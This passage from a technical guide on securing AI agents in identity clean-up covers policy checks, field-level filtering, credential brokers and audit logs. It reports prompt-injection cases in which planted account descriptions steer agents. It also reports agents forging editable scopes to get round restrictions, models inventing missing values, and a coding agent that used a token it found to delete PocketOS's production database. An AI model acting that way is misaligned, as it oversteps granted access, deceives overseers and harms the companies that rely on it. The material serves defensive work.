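If the call passes, the agent receives a signed token for that action and resource. In the sample policy for a bank transfer, the token works once and expires after 30 seconds.

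If an attacker planted a description with instructions to disable the security team's accounts during the clean-up, the rule on sources would make the system reject the calls, because those account names would appear only in untrusted text. The rule would not protect an account that is on the approved list by mistake.

In tests on 949 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark and 1,054 from InjecAgent, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate for every model tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate was zero on both benchmarks. The results come from single runs, and they do not show that AgentCap is better than Progent, because models differ in how well they resist attacks unaided. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say the system cannot make up for a source that the company wrongly trusts. A separate checking program also found that their own banking policy contained conflicting rules that made one permission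 impossible to obtain.

Other systems finish the policy before the agent starts work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes generating Cedar rules from an agent's instructions and tool definitions, with a critic that sends faulty drafts back. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also have a model draft the rules, but a solver then searches for counterexamples. For the clean-up, the solver could look for any combination of values that lets an agent disable a production account without a second approval. Administrators confirm the finished policy, which then stays fixed. ActGov still uses a language model during the task to fill in some of the policy's inputs, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A verified rule can therefore give the wrong answer if one of its inputs is wrong, as the Cedar policy can.

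### Permitted calls that are harmful together

A policy can approve every call correctly and still allow a harmful result. Suppose two service accounts run the same backup. Disabling either one is harmless, but disabling both stops the backup. The ticket leak described earlier is another example, because the agent is allowed both to read the list of powerful accounts and to write to tickets.

Computer Weekly's *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* describes an agent that meets a difficult error while reconciling accounts and decides that data on wealthy customers would help explain it. Its permissions cover those data, so no check fails, even though the agent has gone beyond its assigned task. The article recommends including a stated purpose in every call so that the policy can check it. AgentCap also checks a stated purpose on each call, but the model supplies it,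 so a hijacked agent can give "clean-up" as the purpose of any request.

Checking each call against what happened before it is more reliable. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAgent, which keeps a graph of how information moves between tools and agents. Every tool has labels for what it acts on, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. One rule blocks the agent from making a sensitive change after it reads unfiltered text from an external source. In the researchers' tests, SEAgent stopped every attack.

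If the company labels the account records as external and unfiltered, that rule would block the clean-up, much as Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling would. If the company labels them as internal, the rule would not protect against a planted description. Removing the descriptions before the agent receives the records would avoid having to choose between these labels. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, whereas Cedar denies such calls by default. SEAgent's protection therefore depends on somebody having foreseen the harmful combination.

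Liu tested for leaks on real MCP servers. Checks on single calls stopped the agent from writing where it had no permission, but not from putting sensitive text in a message to a permitted recipient. A limit on the whole session stopped these leaks only by also refusing unrelated work. The method that worked gave the agent a sealed reference to the data instead of the text, and checked the reference whenever the agent passed it on. The agent could then forward a sealed list of accounts to the right team, but could not read the list to judge which accounts to disable.

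Splitting work between agents can hide a dangerous combination of permissions. If one agent can read identity records and another can post to public tickets, neither holds both permissions, but a message from the first to the second can make the records public. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across all of a company's agents before they start work, so the company can redesign the permissions or add an approval step.

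### Authority gained through a new resource

An agent can also gain authority by creating something that has privileges of its own. Suppose the clean-up agent needs to check whether the yearly billing export still works, and the company lets it create test jobs. Every job runs under an account. If the agent chooses the svc-billing-export account, the job can change customer records, which neither the administrator nor the agent may do. A policy that checks only whether the agent may create a test job will allow this.

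Cloud providers have a partial solution. Amazon requires one permission to start a virtual machine and another to give it a particular role, and Google has a similar rule for service accounts. The company can do the same by treating "attach this account" as a separate action in its policy and allowing it only for accounts made for testing.

This works if the request names the account. Sometimes the provider chooses, and the same permitted request can return a machine with a read-only role or one with much broader access. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, therefore add a second decision after the resource exists:

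1. The system quarantines the new resource, so the agent cannot use it yet.
2. Trusted software asks the provider what the resource can actually do.
3. The system compares the answer with the limits of the task, counting everything else the agent has acquired.
4. If the resource fits, the agent receives a reference through which it can use the resource, but no credential. If information is missing, the resource stays in quarantine.

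Counting an agent's acquisitions together matters because small ones can add up. An agent with permission for one active worker might register four free ones under different names, and a spending limit would not stop it. Cancelling a purchase is not enough either, because a working credential may remain after the refund.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, the method accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When they connected it to Docker, which runs programs in containers, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorization. They designed the cases themselves, and their guarantees hold only if every new resource passes through the system and the provider describes it accurately. The second condition may be hard to meet, because none of the 32 items they examined from five existing sources of resource information contained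 everything needed for the decision.

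## Filtering identity records field by field

Once a policy check lets the clean-up agent read the svc-billing-export record, the agent normally receives the whole record, including fields it doesn't need. Field-level filtering removes or masks individual fields before the agent receives the record, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent pass them on.

### The full record and the agent's version

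*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists what a company should record about every AI identity, including its owner, business purpose, access grants and next review date. The invented company's records for service accounts are similar, but also include each account's keys, last use and a free-text description.

The company can decide which fields the agent needs by using the test in *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which counts a field as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Under this test, the people responsible for the work and the data make that judgement, not the agent.

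| Field | Full record | Agent's version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | svc-billing-export | svc-billing-export | Kept, because the agent has to name the account it wants to disable |
| Owner | T. Lindqvist, t.lindqvist@example.com | person-31 | Masked, because the agent only has to group accounts by owner |
| Owner's status | Left on 13 March 2026 | Left | Coarsened, because the exact date is personal data |
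| State | Enabled | Enabled | Kept, because a disabled account needs no action |
| Purpose | Yearly totals for the billing team | Finance | Coarsened to the department the agent should ask |
| Privileges | Read and write, customer database | (none) | Dropped, because the policy check handles them |
| Key | key-7f3a, created 9 May 2023 | (none) | Dropped, because its age does not show whether anyone needs the account |
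| Last use | 7 May 2026, 02:14, from 10.20.4.17 | More than 180 days ago | Coarsened, because the time and address would help an intruder |
| Used since the owner left | Not stored | Yes | Computed from the two exact dates |
| Next review | 1 February 2027 | (none) | Dropped, because the clean-up does not depend on it |
| Description | "Runs the export. Old password still works:", followed by the password | (none) | Dropped, because it can hold secrets and instructions |

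The policy decision point still receives the exact values, so it can require a second approval for an account that can write to production. If the agent leaks its list, anyone who reads it learns which accounts have no owner but not which of them are powerful.

*PromptPET* (2026), which hides personal details in questions people send to AI agents, also uses random noise. Noise would work poorly for this record because an error of a few days could move an account across the 90-day limit in the company's policy.

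### Where to put the filter

| Place | What a misled agent can obtain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Every field the tool offers | The agent chooses the fields |
| The database | Only the columns its account may read | The company has to control the database |
| A gateway on the way back | Only the fields the gateway passes, unless the agent has another route | The gateway handles the full record and has to recognise every field |
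| A computed answer | One yes or no for each account | The agent cannot notice an exception |

Filtering in the query works only if the agent requests just the fields it needs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,182 tasks on invented records, with no attacker involved. In one healthcare task, the agent could request two named laboratory results or use `fields="*"`, which also returned the patient's national identity number and home address. Other tasks tested whether agents opened unnecessary files. Across all the tasks, ten models took data they did not need in 7% to 52% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate and completed the most tasks (86%), while Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest rate and completed 54%.

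The company can take this choice away from the model by offering a tool with no `fields` argument. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a system that holds several customers' data. When a tool let the agent name a customer, the tool checked the agent's rights correctly but still served all 26 requests for a customer outside the task, because the agent's credential covered several customers. Without that argument, the agent could not make such a request. In 12 of 56 trials, however, agents got around the restriction by forging the scope, which they could edit. The list of permitted fields, like the list of approved accounts, therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

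In a database, the usual tool is a view, a stored query that behaves like a table. An administrator creates a view with only the permitted columns and gives the agent's account access to the view but not to the underlying table. Baig and colleagues explain that a query naming that table then fails with an error. If the filter is in application code instead, anyone who gets past that code can read everything the application can. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) reports that large data warehouses already generate masking views automatically for each declared purpose.

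A company that uses Entra or Okta cannot add views to the vendor's database, so it will probably need a gateway. The gateway can be ordinary software that copies permitted fields into a new record, or a trained filter for less structured data. *Minim* (2026) describes a local web-page filter that passed on about 12% of page elements and kept about 95% of the content that tasks needed. General language models prompted to do the same job kept slightly more of the needed content but passed on 26% to 35% of the elements and leaked more.

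A computed answer reveals the least. A trusted program applies the rule to the exact data and shows the agent only whether svc-billing-export is a candidate for disabling. But the program has then done much of the clean-up itself, and the agent can't spot cases that the rule's author overlooked. Computed answers work best for single facts, such as whether anyone has used the account since its owner left.

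### Adding column rules to an existing database

Some companies copy their identity data into their own database, often MySQL or PostgreSQL. Both can already grant access to named columns, but the grant cannot depend on circumstances such as the time of day. Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte (2026), in *ARCADE*, add attribute-based rules to these databases with small plug-ins and a few changes to the core code, at little cost in speed. A query from the clean-up agent would go through these steps:

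1. The database checks its own grants. If they allow the query, it runs, and nothing else happens.
2. If they do not, the plug-in sends a request to a separate server that runs Cedar, the policy language used in the clean-up policy. The request includes the user, the action, the table or column, the time and the network address.
3. If a Cedar rule permits the access, the database runs the query. If no rule does, or the server fails to answer, the database refuses.

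ARCADE can therefore add access but never remove it. If the agent's account can already read the whole accounts table, a new Cedar rule that permits only three columns changes nothing, because the database never checks the rule. The administrator has to revoke the broad grant first.

Yelisetty and colleagues chose this order so that a faulty or compromised Cedar server could not lock out people who already had access, but such a server could still give the agent too much access. They also rely on Cedar to refuse access when it cannot evaluate a rule, but skipping a forbid rule can allow access that the rule should have blocked, as with the missing `canWriteProduction` field in the clean-up policy.

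The database itself enforces the decision, which is an advantage over a proxy that anyone with a direct database connection can bypass. ARCADE's checks cover databases, tables, columns and stored routines. They do not change the values in a column, so the company still needs a view to turn "7 May 2026" into "more than 180 days ago". That view also needs a condition to leave out accounts that have an owner.

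### Why an instruction is not a filter

Giving the model the full record and telling it to ignore the description and the privileges would be easier than filtering them out, but would leave both fields in the text the model works from. Baig and colleagues point out that the instruction is also text, and has no priority over an attacker's text.

*TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep a value private when they need it for their work. Each of the 500 test cases had a document, a task that required a private value such as a passport number, and an attack that asked for the same value. Most attacks in the main comparison were plain questions that needed no skill. Of the 22 models, every one that completed more than 60% of the tasks gave the value away in more than 73% of the attacks. Stricter privacy prompts reduced both the leaks and the number of tasks completed.

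Some models also acted on unsupported claims of authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected private values 26 percentage points less often when the user's message included a statement that the user was authorised than when it included a statement that the user was not. The model could not check either statement.

Moon and colleagues argue that no instruction can bring the risk to zero. A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so a value in its context always has some chance of appearing in the output. If that chance is at least ε at each of N steps of an attack, then:

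**probability of a leak ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ**

If ε is 1 in 1,000 at each step, an attack of 1,000 steps succeeds at least 63% of the time. The argument shows that a leak is possible but not that it is likely in practice, because ε could be far smaller. The test results are better evidence that the risk was large for the models of the time.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a privacy instruction reduced how often models took unnecessary data, from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marking the data as confidential was less reliable. When the researchers later asked for the protected information, five of the ten models revealed it at least 3 percentage points more often in cases with a marker than in cases without one.

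### Leakage and completed tasks

A leakage measurement means little without the task completion rate, because an agent that refuses every task leaks nothing. Moon and colleagues replaced each private value with a placeholder, such as `[PRIVATE_buyer_ein]`, before the document reached the model. The model put the placeholder in its tool call, and the tool swapped in the real value. A credential broker applies a similar idea to passwords and keys.

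*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on what agents send. Web agents filled in forms for job applications, product returns, travel and medical visits, using a summary from the user that lacked one required value. The agents could also access more sensitive files, and the forms encouraged extra detail. Before each form was sent, a separate model compared it with the summary and cleared any optional field whose contents the summary did not support.

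*ToolMinimize* (2026) also trims outgoing data, specifically the arguments of tool calls. Without it, agents included almost six sensitive items in each call, about 3.7 of them unnecessary.

| Control | Leakage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in place of private values (Moon and colleagues) | At most 10% of attacks succeeded, with exact masking | Close to the rate without masking |
| Check before sending a form (Cheong and colleagues) | Disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2% | 65.0% before and after |
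| Strict instructions on sources and fields (Cheong and colleagues) | Tasks completed without a leak rose from 10.3% to 23.3% of runs | Fell to 29.8%, from 41.1% or 52.8% |
| Trimming tool arguments (*ToolMinimize*) | Privacy cost of 0.59 | 100% |
| Privacy-Checker, a rival method in the same test | Privacy cost of 0.47 | 3% |

The studies define leakage differently, so the figures are comparable only within each study. *GapLeak* gives two baseline completion rates for the strict instructions, but the rate under those instructions was lower than both.

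Filters outside the agent did much better than instructions in these tests, though each had favourable conditions. The keys worked well when the researchers marked the private fields exactly. When software had to find those fields in images of documents, it missed some and covered harmless text, so both privacy and accuracy fell. Identity records are easier to mask because most of their fields have labels. The check on forms could not lower the completion rate because it never touched required fields. It therefore missed the sensitive details that GPT-5.4 sometimes put there. It also did not stop the agent from reading the sensitive files.

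None of these experiments used identity records, and newer models may leak less. A company that filters the records does not have to rely on the model leaking less, because the model cannot reveal a field it never received.

### Free text and new fields

The description of svc-billing-export contains a working password, which no rule based on field names would find. Software can remove secrets from the text, but it misses some. In *RedactionBench* (2026), a test on 200 documents, the best systems averaged 0.71 on its redaction score, and OpenAI's specialised Privacy Filter scored 0.58.

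Dropping the whole description also removes a route for prompt injection. The agent's version of the record has no free text except the account name, and the company can restrict names to letters, digits and hyphens. However, the description might contain the only note that a job runs once a year. A separate program could extract how often the job runs and return a value from a fixed list, such as "monthly", "yearly" or "unknown".

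Identity systems also gain new fields. Suppose an update adds `recoveryCode`, which lets someone regain access to an account. A filter that removes a list of forbidden fields will pass the code to the agent until someone notices, while one that passes only a list of permitted fields will drop it from the start. The second kind can also hide a useful new field, such as `jobSchedule`, but that mistake is easier to correct than a leak.

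ARCADE has a similar weakness if an administrator writes a rule for a whole database, because the rule applies to every new table as soon as the Cedar server has a record of that table. Yelisetty and colleagues recommend separate rules for sensitive tables.

### What several permitted answers reveal

The agent can sometimes work out a dropped field from answers it is allowed to receive. Suppose the company hides the privileges of single accounts but lets the agent ask for totals, provided that each total is at least five. The agent already knows that svc-billing-export is the only account without an owner in the finance department:

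| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many accounts without an owner can write to the customer database? | 7 |
| How many of them are outside finance? | 6 |

The two totals differ by one, which shows that svc-billing-export can write to the customer database. Both totals pass the minimum, and neither on its own reveals anything about a single account.

Coarsened dates have the same problem if the agent can choose the threshold. It could ask whether the last use was more than 180 days ago, then more than 270, then more than 225, halving the range each time. If the last use was within the past year, nine questions are enough to find the exact day. The company can prevent this by fixing the bands in advance.

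A refusal can also reveal a hidden field. The agent learns from the policy check that disabling svc-billing-export needs a second approval because the account can write to production. Leaving the reason out of the message would not help much, since production access is the only reason a second approval is required. The agent could test every account on its list this way. To keep the privileges hidden, the system would have to accept all requests with the same reply and send the sensitive ones to a person without revealing to the agent which they were.

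People who read the agent's messages can also draw conclusions from them. In 950 test cases, *InferPriv* (2026) had a separate model read an assistant's replies and guess sensitive facts about the user. The replies revealed far more through indirect clues than through direct statements. In the clean-up, a ticket that requires approval from two managers for one account and from nobody for the next would be such a clue.

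Surapani and colleagues describe limiting what an agent can accumulate over many permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The company can prevent most of the combinations in these examples by offering a few fixed reports instead of free queries, but this also removes some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

### Joins across systems

A filter on the identity system does not cover the ticket system. If an old ticket shows that svc-billing-export corrects invoices in the customer database, the agent can match the account name and learn of the privilege that the filter removed from the identity record.

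Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 cases of this kind for *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a directory later shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single conversation reveals the secret. The researchers then gave an agent an ordinary task that did not require the secret.

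An agent that received the full history revealed the complete secret in 22.9% of cases and completed 18.1% of the tasks. With six memory systems that each retrieved at most five items, the agent revealed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases and completed 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks. Giving the agent less information reduced leaks without consistently lowering task completion, although the model was small and did poorly at the tasks in every condition.

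Yang and colleagues also removed the identifiers that linked the records but left the sensitive values visible. This could change whether the agent revealed the secret. The company can apply this finding by giving the former owner a different reference in each system, such as person-31 in the identity system and person-86 in the ticket system. A trusted program then has to do any matching the task needs.

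Using several agents does not prevent leaks if they answer each other's questions. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested agents that each held one harmless part of a secret. When each agent tried to infer the questioner's intent, the agents leaked less but also performed worse on honest requests. Letting them consult one another before answering gave a better balance between preventing leaks and serving honest requests.

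### When a missing field leads to a wrong answer

Filtering can also make the agent's work worse. The owner of svc-billing-export left in March 2026, but the account was active on 7 May, so something other than its owner was using it. An agent that saw only "left" and "more than 180 days ago" would mistake the account for an abandoned one. With the computed field "used since the owner left", the agent can detect this activity without seeing the dates.

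The last-use band has a similar fault. "More than 180 days ago" covers both an account idle for 212 days and one idle for three years, but only the first could belong to a job that runs every year. Adding a band for more than 400 days would separate them and reveal little more. Zhang and colleagues' test excludes information that merely confirms a conclusion. It would be easy to misapply in a clean-up, where a field that looks like extra confirmation may be the one that shows an account is still in use.

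*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) describes the same trade-off in agents that operate phone apps. The agents completed more tasks when the filter left in the private information a task required, but still fewer than with no filter, largely because the detection software missed some private details and flagged other information that wasn't private.

A model may also fill in a missing field itself. In the job applications that Cheong and colleagues tested, the user's summary lacked an email address, and three of the six models invented one in every run. The false addresses failed the form's checks, but an invented date of last use would look like a real one in the clean-up agent's report.

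The filter should label a field as "withheld" instead of leaving it blank, since the agent could take a blank to mean that the account has never been used. The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. If the filtered record of svc-billing-export does not settle the matter, the agent can report that it cannot tell and send the question to finance.

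## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot see

Finance confirms that it needs the yearly billing export and takes over svc-billing-export. The company therefore keeps the account but wants to rotate its 2023 key, or replace it with a new one, because forgotten scripts may contain copies. The agent should not see either key, since anyone with a working key can change customer records. It can still rotate the key through a credential broker, a service that holds a credential and uses it for the agent without showing it to the model.

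### Facts about a credential and its secret value

Most identity work needs only facts about a key, such as its age, owner and last use, and not its secret value:

| Task | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Find keys more than a year old | The creation date |
| Find out whether anyone uses a key | The date of last use |
| Ask someone to confirm that an account needs its key | The owner |
| Disable a key | The key's identifier |
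| Check whether a key in an old script is the current one | A yes or no from a trusted program that compares them |
| Replace a key or test that it works | A way to have the secret value used |

For key rotation, the company can add the key's identifier and creation date to the agent's filtered record without including the secret value. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that similarly shows each stored connection's type, scope and state (such as "active" or "expired"), but not the secret.

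### Rotating the 2023 key

Suppose the administrator has allowed the agent to rotate this one key, and a second person has also approved because the account can write to the customer database.

1. The agent sends the broker a tool call with the operation, `rotate_key`, and an opaque handle, `cred-4417`. The handle is a name that reveals nothing about the credential and works only at the broker.
2. The broker identifies the agent from its authenticated connection. It then checks that the grant covers this agent, operation and credential, and that it has not expired.
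3. The broker looks up the handle and finds the 2023 key, along with the only address to which it may send that key. It builds the request, adds the key and sends it to the identity system, which lets an account replace its own key.
4. The identity system returns a new key. The broker stores it and delivers it to the place where the export job reads its key. An administrator registered that place earlier, and the agent cannot change it.
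5. The broker signs in with the new key to make sure it works, then disables the old one.
6. The broker copies a few permitted fields into a new result and sends that to the agent:

```json
{
  "status": "rotated",
  "credential": "cred-4417",
  "newKeyId": "key-c90e",
  "created": "2026-12-05",
  "oldKey": "disabled"
}
```

The agent can now record in the ticket that key-c90e has replaced the old key. It still has no permission to issue keys for the account, because `rotate_key` is a separate operation that never returns a key.

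The sign-in test matters because the export runs only once a year, so a broken key could go unnoticed for months. The company should also disable the old key but not delete it until the export has run, so that an administrator can re-enable it if another job turns out to rely on it.

The procedure assumes that the 2023 key is already in the broker. If the only copies are in scripts that nobody can find, the broker itself needs administrative access to create the first replacement, which makes it a more powerful service.

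### Giving the agent a short-lived token instead

If the company gave the agent a ten-minute token that allowed it to replace the key, the identity system would return the new key to the agent. That key might remain valid for years after the token expired.

Short-lived tokens also have a weakness in tasks that create no new credential. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization by exposure" for the common practice of giving an agent a secret so that it can act. It defines reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation, which a ten-minute token normally provides. A hijacked agent has this authority even if the token is bound to the agent's own signing key.

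| | Short-lived token | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A working credential | A handle |
| If the agent sends it to an attacker | It works until it expires, unless it is bound to the agent's key | It is useless outside the broker |
| What rotation returns to the agent | The new key | The new key's identifier and date |
| If the issuer or broker fails | Existing tokens work until they expire | Work that needs the credential stops |

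A short-lived token is still the practical choice for some software. A database program, for example, may need to open its own connection and keep it open, using a protocol the broker does not support. A narrow, short-lived token may also be safe enough for reading account records, and it leaves the company with one less service to run.

### Two designs and a test

MiniScope, the system by Zhu and colleagues that picks the smallest set of scopes for a task, also works as a broker. The agent receives a session token and attaches it to each tool call. MiniScope intercepts the call and checks it against the permissions the user has granted. If the permissions cover the call, MiniScope forwards it with the user's real credentials. Zhu and colleagues keep those credentials from the agent because it could otherwise submit a harmless plan to get them and then carry out a different one.

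Delinea (2025) released an open-source MCP server that connects agents to its platform, where companies store passwords and manage access. In Help Net Security's *Delinea releases free open-source MCP server to secure AI agents*, the company's product chief, Phil Calvin, says the server offers only defined functions, so that AI tools "never see raw credentials". According to Delinea, policies limit which functions an agent can use, and authentication uses short-lived tokens. Delinea also says that agents can manage users, roles and secrets through the server, so an agent that cannot read a password may still be able to give someone else access to it. Companies therefore have to choose the functions carefully.

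In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested the vault made by their employer, Corvic. They ran code in the environment where Corvic's agents run theirs, with one stored connection available at a time. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code never held the GitHub token. They searched the environment's 20 variables and 12 common storage places for secrets and found none. They then sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to OpenAI's interface. The token did not appear in the echoes, and OpenAI's interface reported that the request had no credential.

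All 16 checks passed, which is good evidence that the basic mechanism works. But the test was small and did not cover redirects, in which a permitted service sends the caller on to another address. During the test, a request to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service required it in the web address. No secret leaked, but an agent relying on that connection could not have done its work.

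### Harm through permitted operations

Kenney and colleagues scored several threats with and without the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each from 1 to 5. The scores are the vendor's own judgement, but their order is plausible:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent sends a secret to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
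| A secret leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Planted instructions mislead the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The last score falls least because hiding a token does not reduce what the token can do. A vault that adds the token to any request for a permitted address can undo some of its own protection. With such a vault, the clean-up agent could ask the identity system for a new key and read it in the response. Kenney and colleagues recommend separately checking the address, method and path of every request. The fixed `rotate_key` operation is safer still because the agent does not write the request.

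A fixed operation can also do damage. Suppose an agent's grant covers every service account's key, and a planted description leads the agent to rotate the key of svc-log-monitor, which reads its key from a file that the broker does not update. The old key then stops working, and the security alerts stop too. A grant that covers only `cred-4417` would prevent this.

The broker also has to know which program is calling. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, places a small broker beside each agent that the agent reaches over a local connection. The broker limits the rate, size and destination of requests. Malicious code that gets into the agent's container cannot read the keys, but it can send requests over the same connection. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a broker that refuses requests from programs it did not launch. Some operating systems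 cannot reliably show which program started another, so the design also requires human approval for high-risk actions.

### Secrets in results and error messages

A service may include the secret in its reply, for instance in an error message that repeats the failed request. If the broker forwards that reply, the secret enters the model's context.

Debugging output is a common route for this kind of leak. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. Of the 1,371 leaks they attributed to careless development, 73.5% came from ordinary commands that print information for the programmer. On a conventional server, that text would go to a log, but agent frameworks often pass it to the model, so someone can retrieve the secret by asking the agent about it.

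The broker holds the secret, so it can search each reply for the exact value and remove it, but this misses altered copies. One skill in Chen and colleagues' sample contained a secret encoded in Base64, which anyone can decode but an exact search would not match. If the broker instead copies only permitted fields into a new result, as in the rotation, it does not have to detect every form a secret could take. The agent then gets an error code such as `new_key_rejected` in place of the original message, and a person who needs the details can look them up in the broker.

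Keys sent in a web address, like the one for the economic data service, need extra care because programs routinely write full addresses to their logs. Kenney and colleagues advise removing these keys from logs, along with authorization headers and cookies.

### The broker as a target

A broker puts secrets that were once spread across many programs in one place. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored for their applications. Kenney and colleagues describe the incident but caution that the disclosure does not show that the intruders took or used every secret.

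An attacker could gain more than the stored secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers that add a provider's key to requests for language models. Such a router handles every prompt, response and tool output in plain text, and the agent cannot tell whether the router has altered a response. Someone who controlled the clean-up company's broker could similarly falsely report that a rotation had succeeded.

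Encrypting the stored secrets helps little if the key that unlocks them is stored alongside. SUDP, the protocol by Yu and colleagues, therefore involves the user in unlocking them:

1. The agent proposes one operation, such as rotating `cred-4417`.
2. The administrator reviews it on her own device and approves with a passkey, a sign-in key that her device protects.
3. Her device signs a fingerprint of that operation together with a fresh value from the broker, so nobody can reuse the approval or apply it to another operation. It also sends the broker the key that unlocks the secret.
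4. The broker unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

A thief who copies the broker's storage cannot unlock the secrets without the user's device. But an attacker who can read the broker's memory can take a secret while the broker is using it, unless the broker runs on hardware that protects memory. Yu and colleagues proved most of the protocol's security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions and released a working version. Each operation needs a separate approval, so the protocol suits occasional credential rotation better than thousands of routine reads.

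A secret that leaks from a broker still works for whoever holds it. Ganesan proposes replacing these secrets with a separate key for each service, kept in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key. Ganesan has not built the full system, and services would have to accept these signatures. Until they do, a broker has to keep ordinary secrets for many of them.

### Secrets in files the agent can read

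A broker protects a secret only if the agent cannot find another copy. Many copies exist in the files that configure agents and their tools:

- Chen and colleagues found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills from a large public marketplace, or 3.1%. Of those, 437 were careless and 83 were malicious. In tests with dummy credentials, the researchers could exploit 466 of the 520.
- Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched 10,008 public code repositories that contained agent configurations. In 3.18% of them, the search matched text that looked like a credential. Madatha did not check whether the matches were real.
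- GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) still worked. GitGuardian sells software that finds such secrets.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of skills an agent uses. At a rate of 3.1%, if someone installed 20 skills at random from Chen and colleagues' sample, the chance that at least one leaked a credential would be about 46%. All of these figures come from public files, so they do not show how common the problem is inside companies.

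Developers often put secrets in these files because they are following setup instructions. According to GitGuardian, popular MCP setup guides recommend placing keys directly in configuration files. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

A developer who finds a leaked key has to rotate it as well as delete it, because other people's copies of the project may still contain it. After Chen and colleagues reported the leaks they found, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a secret was written into the code, but the removed secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

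### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent found a token in a file and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the token was in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the interface of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main points. It does not name the customer, but says that the agent found a long-lived token, which covered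 the whole account, on the user's machine. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* connects Railway's post to PocketOS and confirms that Railway recovered the data.

Railway already let customers limit a token to a single project, or to one environment within it. A token for the staging environment should not have been able to delete anything in production. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

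A broker alone would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent could still have read the token from the file and called Railway directly. Calvin similarly warns that companies using Delinea's server have to make sure their agents do not bypass the controlled tools. A company can enforce this by blocking the agent's network access to every service except the broker, and by running the agent where it cannot open files that hold credentials.

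Searching for old copies is worthwhile too, but nobody can be sure of finding them all. Rotation makes the remaining copies useless. Once the broker disables the 2023 key of svc-billing-export, an agent that finds it in an old script can no longer use it to reach the customer database.

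## Audit logs: reconstructing who authorised what

Suppose finance had never replied about svc-billing-export. A second person approved the change, and the clean-up agent disabled the account on 5 December 2026. On 7 May 2027, the yearly billing export fails. An investigator has to find out who had the account disabled, on whose authority, under which rule, and exactly what changed. The answers should be in the audit log, where the company's systems record requests, decisions and changes.

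### What an entry has to contain

This invented entry would answer the investigator's questions:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:12:07Z",
  "person": "admin@example.com",
  "agent": "cleanup-agent",
  "role": "identity-admin",
  "scope": "disable 140 listed accounts until 10:15",
  "resource": "svc-billing-export",
  "action": "disable",
  "decision": "allow",
  "policyVersion": "cleanup-policy-7",
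  "facts": {
    "ownerStatus": "left",
    "daysSinceLastUse": 212,
    "canWriteProduction": true
  },
  "approvedBy": "security-lead@example.com",
  "change": { "state": { "old": "enabled", "new": "disabled" } },
  "correlationId": "req-58e1"
}
```

| Field | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|
| `person`, `agent` | The administrator delegated the task and the agent made the request, as the token's subject and actor fields showed |
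| `role`, `scope` | The agent relied on her role, but only for 140 accounts and only until 10:15 |
| `resource`, `action` | The agent asked to disable this account |
| `decision`, `policyVersion` | Version 7 of the policy allowed the request |
| `facts` | The policy relied on these values at that moment |
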